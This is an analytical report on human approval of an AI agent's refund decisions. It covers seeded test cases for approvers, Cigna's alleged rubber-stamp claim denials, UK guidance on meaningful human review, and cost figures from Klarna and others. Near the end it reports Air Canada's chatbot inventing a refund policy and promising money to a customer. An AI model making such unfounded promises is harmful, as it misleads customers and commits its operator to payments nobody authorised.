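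Rejections are much easier to check because there are so few. An approver who catches half of the bad requests and refuses 2% of the valid ones rejects about three requests a day. A colleague could recheck all of them for $6 and reverse the wrong ones, often before the customer complains.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

To calculate a catch rate, the retailer needs to know how many bad requests the approver saw. With seeded cases it does know, because it put them there. If she rejects a share q of n seeded cases, the 95% interval for her catch rate on such cases is approximately

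q ± 1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) / n)

For an approver who catches half of them, at five seeded cases a day:

| Seeded cases | Working days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19% to 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 20 | 40% to 60% |
| 385 | 77 | 45% to 55% |

Fifty cases cost $100 of her time and raise the mean wait for real customers from 8 minutes to about 9. If she catches 25 of them, the retailer can be fairly confident that reviewing large refunds is worthwhile, because the bottom of the interval for her catch rate is above the break-even rate of 24%. It is also just above the 35% she needs if she wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests. But 50 cases are far too few to show whether training has raised her catch rate from 50% to 60%. They also give little information about particular kinds of bad request, since with five kinds there are only ten cases of each.

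Testing a reviewer with seeded cases can overstate how many bad requests she normally catches. Five seeded cases a day raise the share of bad requests she sees from 2% to nearly 7%, which may improve her detection. If her sensitivity (d′) is 2 and she treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally serious, she would catch 37% of bad requests instead of 17%. The improvement may disappear when the seeding stops.

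Seeded cases also resemble bad requests that somebody has already discovered, and those are probably easier to catch. Suppose half of all bad requests are of this easier kind, and the reviewer catches 60% of them but only 10% of the rest. Her true catch rate is then 35%, although she scores 60% on the test.

An approver who rejects anything slightly odd could also score high, so the retailer should read the score together with the recheck of her rejections. The retailer could also seed some unusual but valid requests, such as the version of the espresso machine case in which the shop really did ignore the customer's email.

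Seeded cases can also show whether activity logs are a sign of real scrutiny. If a reviewer catches 70% of seeded cases when she opens the original email and 20% when she doesn't, the retailer has good reason to keep tracking whether she opens it. If the rates are the same, opening the email may be only a habit.

### Building realistic and safe test cases

Airports use an established version of this test, called threat image projection, in which fictitious weapons are added to X-rays of real bags. Many countries require it, according to Becker and colleagues. A screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training. Becker and colleagues also suggest that spreading test cases through a shift could show when a screener's performance dips and they need a break.

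A screener's score covers only the kinds of threat in the image library. If screeners came to recognize the library's pictures, their scores would overstate how well they find real weapons.

A refund version of this test is harder to build because a fictitious request needs a customer, an order, a conversation and a courier record that all agree, while a fictitious gun only has to look right in one image. The easiest way is to reuse a bad request that the retailer has already discovered and change the name, address, product and dates. The retailer's own agent should write the case summary, because one written by an employee might stand out. The cases should arrive at ordinary times and be for ordinary amounts. The retailer could check the fictitious requests by mixing 20 of them with 20 discovered bad ones and asking a colleague which are which. If the colleague can tell them apart, the approver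 probably can too.

The payment system should hold the list of seeded cases and block payment on them, even if the approver accepts them. Neither the approver nor the agent should be able to see the list. As a second safeguard, each seeded refund should be directed to an account the retailer owns. The retailer also needs to keep these cases out of its refund totals, its fraud statistics and any data it uses to train the agent.

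Seeded cases should not use real customers' accounts, since a rejection could leave a fraud warning on them. If the approver emails the fictitious customer for a photo, someone running the test has to reply. The test also takes time away from real customers, which is a reason to seed fewer cases when the queue is long. It still seems better to seed one or two on busy days than none, because otherwise the retailer won't learn how the approver performs when she is most likely to rush.

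Managers should tell approvers that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones. Approvers would find out eventually, and they have more reason to accept a test they were told about.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

One of the best-documented allegations of nominal review comes from health insurance, where the reviewers approved refusals instead of payments. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, signed denials of certain claims in batches. Software had flagged the claims because they didn't match PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), Cigna's list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses.

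According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas four-minute reviews would have taken 20,000 hours. The number of denials alone suggests quick reviews. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she had less than ten seconds for each.

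Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, it said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a further statement that the review takes place after treatment and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

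Cigna's description of what the doctors saw is consistent with a very short review. A person can quickly compare a code with a policy, but the software has already done that. A doctor adds something by considering what the codes leave out, such as why the patient needed the test, but former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records.

The case also shows the limits of second opinions and reversals. One patient appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of reversals would be weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

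Cigna's monthly scorecards showed how fast its doctors cleared PxDx cases. For requests to approve treatment in advance, its dashboards listed four minutes per case, according to a later ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group. Some of the company's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. A retailer that records decision times to detect careless approvals could easily end up using them to score reviewers on speed, as Cigna did.

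Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), by Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, let some of their claims about the review process continue. Under the insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds per request.

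The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true for these parts of the ruling, so he did not find that the reviews were a formality. On other evidence, he found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna sends a separate letter for each PxDx denial and had none for those three.

In August 2026, the case was still more than a year from trial, which the court had earlier set for 30 November 2027. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides agreed to dismiss another plaintiff, leaving two. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

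### When the law treats review as meaningful

The California case depends on insurance plans and a state law about who may deny medical care, but data-protection law applies to many more kinds of decision. Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that the special rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved.

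For involvement to be meaningful, a suitably trained reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, take into account the data behind it, and be able to change it. An approver who clicks "approve" without opening anything would fail this test even if she had full authority to say no. Occasional spot checks and sampled audits after the decision would fail too. The ICO also tells firms to record how the person was involved, and the retailer's activity logs could help with this.

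The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. Software rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person makes the final click. Most of the employers it contacted thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making the decisions.

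Ordinary refund decisions probably fall outside these rules. The guidance doesn't mention refunds, but a $22 refund is unlikely to affect anyone as much as its examples, which include refusing credit and freezing a bank account. An agent makes a decision when it weighs a customer's story to judge whether she deserves an exception, but applying a fixed rule that rejects every return after 30 days may not count as a decision by the system, because a person made the choice in advance.

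It is less clear whether refusing a large refund has a significant effect. The ICO looks at the effect on a person's finances and says context matters, so losing $420 could be significant for someone with no savings. If a firm can't reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone. Closing a customer's account or labeling her a fraudster could have a larger effect than refusing one refund.

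Even when the rules apply, they don't forbid most automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026 UK law has moved from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, including letting people contest a decision and have a human review it. The ICO's guidance may also change, since it was a draft open for comment until 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026).

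The retailer's approval gate is poorly suited to these rules because it sends an approver the large refunds the agent proposes, while a customer whom the agent refuses may never reach a person. If the retailer sells to people in Britain, it should let them ask for a human review of any substantial refusal, and the reviewer should read the customer's evidence before upholding the refusal.

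## What approval costs, and what Klarna's record shows

Paying approvers reduces what a firm saves by using an agent. Suppose an employee paid $30 an hour takes 8 minutes to handle a refund request, which costs the retailer $4, while the agent handles one for $0.60. At 2,000 refunds a day, the agent saves $6,800 a day before approvers' wages.

### The retailer's savings

| Refunds sent to an approver | Reviews per day | Cost of review time | Share of the $6,800 | Value of bad refunds reviewed | Stopped at a 50% catch rate |
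|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $200 | 100 | $200 | 3% | $840 | $420 |
| Above $50 | 400 | $800 | 12% | $1,410 | $705 |
| All | 2,000 | $4,000 | 59% | $2,114 | $1,057 |

These costs should be compared with the losses that approval prevents, because the agent would save the same $6,800 a day with no approvals at all. Those losses can't exceed $2,114 a day, so reviewing every refund costs almost twice as much as it could save. A manager who compares the costs only with the agent's savings could decide that the retailer can afford any of the three rules, since it would keep $2,800 a day even if an approver reviewed every refund.

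The $6,800 saving is correct only if employees would have paid the same bad requests as the agent. If they would have rejected half of them, the agent's extra mistakes cost $1,057 a day and the saving falls to about $5,740. Even compared with employees who never made a mistake, the agent would save almost $4,700.

Contacts that the agent can't finish matter more. If it passes a share h of them to an employee who has to start again, the saving per contact is

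$4 × (1 − h) − $0.60

If the agent hands over one-third of contacts to staff, the retailer saves about $4,130 a day instead of $6,800. Those handovers cost 13 times as much as reviewing the 100 largest refunds. If the agent handed over 85% of contacts, the retailer would save nothing.

### What the approver costs in practice

The retailer pays its approver $300 for a ten-hour day. Her 100 reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so $100 of that pays for time when she has no requests to review. The retailer can't simply cut those hours, because her spare time keeps the queue short. If it counts her idle time as part of the cost of reviewing, each review costs $3 instead of $2, and the break-even refund with perfect checking rises from $100 to $150.

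Larger teams of approvers spend a smaller share of their time idle. With a $50 threshold, three approvers cost $900 a day, and 11% of that pays for idle time. If the retailer reviewed every refund, 14 approvers would cost $4,200 a day, but only 5% of that would pay for idle time. The mean wait would be about 5 minutes, according to the Erlang C formula. A small shop with ten large refunds a day would need only $20 of review time, so it would have to give the job to somebody who also does other work.

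Estimating the other costs requires a few more assumptions. A manager who earns $50 an hour spends half an hour a day supervising approvals. Covering ten hours a day, seven days a week, takes two people, and each needs 60 hours of training a year. As before, an hour of waiting costs the retailer $1 in goodwill, and the approver wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests at $50 each.

| Refunds above $200 | Per day |
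|---|---|
| Review time | $200 |
| Idle time | $100 |
| Supervision | $25 |
| Training | $10 |
| Lost business from wrongful refusals | $98 |
| Customers' waiting time | $13 |
| **Total cost** | **$446** |
| **Bad refunds stopped at a 50% catch rate** | **$420** |

Approval gains the retailer $220 a day if review time is the only cost counted. Including the other costs turns that gain into a $26 daily loss and raises the catch rate needed to break even from 24% to 53%. A manager might never notice the loss, because the total cost of approval, $446 a day, is less than 7% of what the agent saves.

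The retailer can recover most of this with the same approver. If she uses her idle time for the 38 daily audits described earlier, the retailer gets $76 of work it would otherwise pay for, and the $26 loss becomes a $50 gain. If the $6 recheck of her rejections reversed half of the wrongful refusals and none of the correct ones, it would save another $49. Choosing which requests she reviews by amount and risk would also help, since she would stop $510 of bad refunds for the same wages.

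Lost business is the least certain item. It also reduces the savings from the agent, because a customer may leave after a bad conversation even if no approver was involved. If one contact in 15 went badly enough to cost the retailer $50 in future sales, the losses would cancel the whole $6,800 in savings. Klarna, the best-known company to have replaced much of its customer service with AI, had a similar worry.

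### Klarna's launch claims

Klarna is a Swedish bank known for "buy now, pay later" loans to online shoppers. In February 2024, it announced an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology. According to the press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected to gain $40 million from the assistant.

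In Sequoia Capital's interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski said that the 700 were contractors from outsourcing firms with many other clients, and that as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job. He described the $40 million as a yearly figure.

If the work of 700 people covers 2.3 million conversations, each person handled about 3,300 a month. At 11 minutes each, that would take 600 hours, so the claim holds only if agents handled nearly four chats at once. Siemiatkowski said agents often did handle several at once, which left customers waiting for replies. He said the assistant's biggest advantage was ending these waits. An approval step brings back some of that waiting for the requests that go through it.

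At the first month's volume, $40 million a year is about $1.45 per conversation, much less than the $3.40 we assumed for the retailer. If the agent saved the retailer only $1.45 per conversation, it would save $2,900 a day. One approver would then cost about 10% of that, and the 14 needed to review every refund would cost more than the agent saved.

Some of Klarna's gain probably didn't depend on AI. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the company had improved its manuals so that the AI could follow them, and that this helped human agents too. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that he also admitted Klarna hadn't been the best at phone menus and online help pages. A retailer that already has good help pages should expect to save less.

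### Klarna's payment disputes

The closest parallel to refund approval in Klarna's record is its use of an AI "co-pilot" in delivery disputes, which came before the chat assistant. When a customer says a parcel never arrived and the shop says it was sent, Klarna has to collect the evidence and decide who bears the cost. These cases needed many emails, and there was always a backlog. According to Siemiatkowski, one team built the co-pilot within two months to help employees decide. About two months later, the team had run out of cases and asked for more.

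He said decisions also improved, because the co-pilot made sure employees considered all the relevant information. That is plausible, since gathering scattered records is tedious and people skip it. But he gave no error rate, and employees who just accepted the co-pilot's suggestions would also have cleared the backlog. To tell which happened, Klarna would need to compare a sample of the assisted decisions with careful reviews of the same evidence.

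The co-pilot also left every decision to Klarna's employees, so they weren't approving an agent's proposals as the retailer's approver does.

### The correction in 2025

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes the plan as an "Uber type of setup", in which freelance agents in Sweden choose their own hours and work from anywhere.

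Klarna had only two of these freelancers at the time, so the change was much smaller than many headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "still AI-first" and, apart from the freelancers, was still not replacing employees who left. Finextra reports that Klarna had earlier shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year through attrition and wanted to reach 2,000.

Siemiatkowski soon replied that the AI was getting more work. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying the AI handled about 1.3 million "errands" a month, which had taken about 800 people. Klarna was hiring people for harder conversations that it used to outsource. As March summarizes his position, AI often does better on basic tasks such as checking a payment's status, while skilled people do better on complex problems.

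The rise from 700 to 800 is weak evidence of how much the AI's workload grew. At launch, one person's work equaled about 3,300 conversations a month, but by May 2025 it equaled about 1,600 errands. One errand may involve several conversations, the AI may have taken on longer cases, or Klarna may have changed how it calculates the figure.

Klarna's claims about satisfaction also seem to conflict with the admission of lower quality. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that the company found no drop in satisfaction after the launch and later rated the assistant "on-par" with human agents. But Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told the publication that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions.

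Both could be true, because the AI and the human agents deal with different questions. An assistant that satisfies 90% of customers with simple questions and 50% of those with hard ones would average 86% if nine in ten of its chats were simple. Human agents who also averaged 86%, but handled mostly hard questions, would be far better at the hard ones. The retailer should therefore compare satisfaction for the same kind of request, such as a late return with a disputed fault.

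Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off employees who knew the business well. Klarna attributes its smaller workforce to attrition, and the 700 were contractors. Either way, a firm can lose the knowledge it needs to judge unusual cases. A retailer that replaces its refund staff with an agent may later struggle to find good approvers, since someone who has never handled a refund may not know which claims are suspicious.

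### Klarna's costs since then

On an earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) said the AI was doing the work of about 853 full-time jobs and had saved $60 million. Siemiatkowski didn't say whether the $60 million was a yearly figure. If it was, and the AI still handled 1.3 million errands a month, the saving was about $3.85 per errand, slightly more than the retailer's assumed $3.40.

Klarna's spending on customer service kept rising. The figures below come from its results for the third quarter of 2025 (Klarna, 2025), its *Form 6-K* (2026) and its results for the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026). The fourth-quarter amounts are adjusted to exclude share-based pay and restructuring, so only their growth rate is comparable with the others.

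| Quarter | Customer service and operations | A year earlier | Increase | Growth in purchases through Klarna | Growth in active consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | 20% | 25% | 32% |
| Q4 2025 (adjusted) | $51 million | $46 million | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | 14% | 18% | 8% |

Service costs grew more slowly than purchases in all three quarters, but by the second quarter of 2026 the cost per active consumer was about 5% higher than a year earlier. Customers were using Klarna more often, which creates more questions. The 10% rise in service costs in the fourth quarter of 2025 was only 2% after Klarna adjusted for exchange rates.

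These costs include operations as well as customer service, and Klarna doesn't report human agents' wages separately, so we can't tell how much its renewed interest in human support has cost. Revenue growth has since slowed, from 27% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, when active consumers rose 7% to 122 million (Klarna, 2026). With slower growth, rising service costs would be harder to absorb.

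Klarna was spending $53 million a quarter on service and operations, or about $212 million a year. If the AI saved $60 million a year, it cut what the company would otherwise have spent by about 22%, even though a spokesperson had said in May that it handled two-thirds of inquiries. One likely reason is that the AI took the cheapest inquiries and left the expensive ones to people. A firm that estimates its savings by multiplying its whole service budget by the share of automated contacts will overestimate them.

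Counting employees can mislead in a similar way. Siemiatkowski said on the earnings call that headcount had fallen by about 47%, while average compensation had risen from $126,000 to $232,000 because Klarna had promised to share its efficiency gains with staff. If both changes cover the same period, the wage bill barely fell.

Klarna moved work between AI and people for reasons of cost and quality. None of these statements gives the share of AI decisions that a person had to approve, the cost of those reviews or the number of mistakes they caught. We can therefore use Klarna's record to check the retailer's $6,800 saving and to show how easily a company can underestimate the value of good service, but not to judge whether human approval of large refunds is worth its cost. The approval figures published for coding agents don't fill this gap, because the work is too different.

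### Other companies that changed course

Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. The survey covered AI projects of every kind and predates today's models, so it is weak evidence of how refund agents perform now. Its results suggest, however, that companies often forecast savings badly. A retailer that forecast savings of $6,800 a day without accounting for the contacts its agent passes to people would save less than expected, even if the agent worked as designed.

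McDonald's used AI to take drive-through orders for three years, then stopped. According to Ivanova, the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream order and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. A limit on quantity would have prevented the McNuggets order without requiring human approval.

Air Canada's case is the closest to the retailer's. Its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot did, but it had to give the customer $880 back. That would pay for 440 four-minute reviews, not counting the cost of the dispute.

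An approval gate that controls only payments would not have prevented this, because the chatbot's mistake was a promise. If the retailer's agent tells a customer that she will get $420 back and the approver rejects the refund, the retailer may have to choose between paying a bad refund and breaking its promise. The agent should therefore tell her that a colleague has to approve the refund, and should quote the official returns policy. Software can also check outgoing messages and hold any that promise a refund before the approver has decided.
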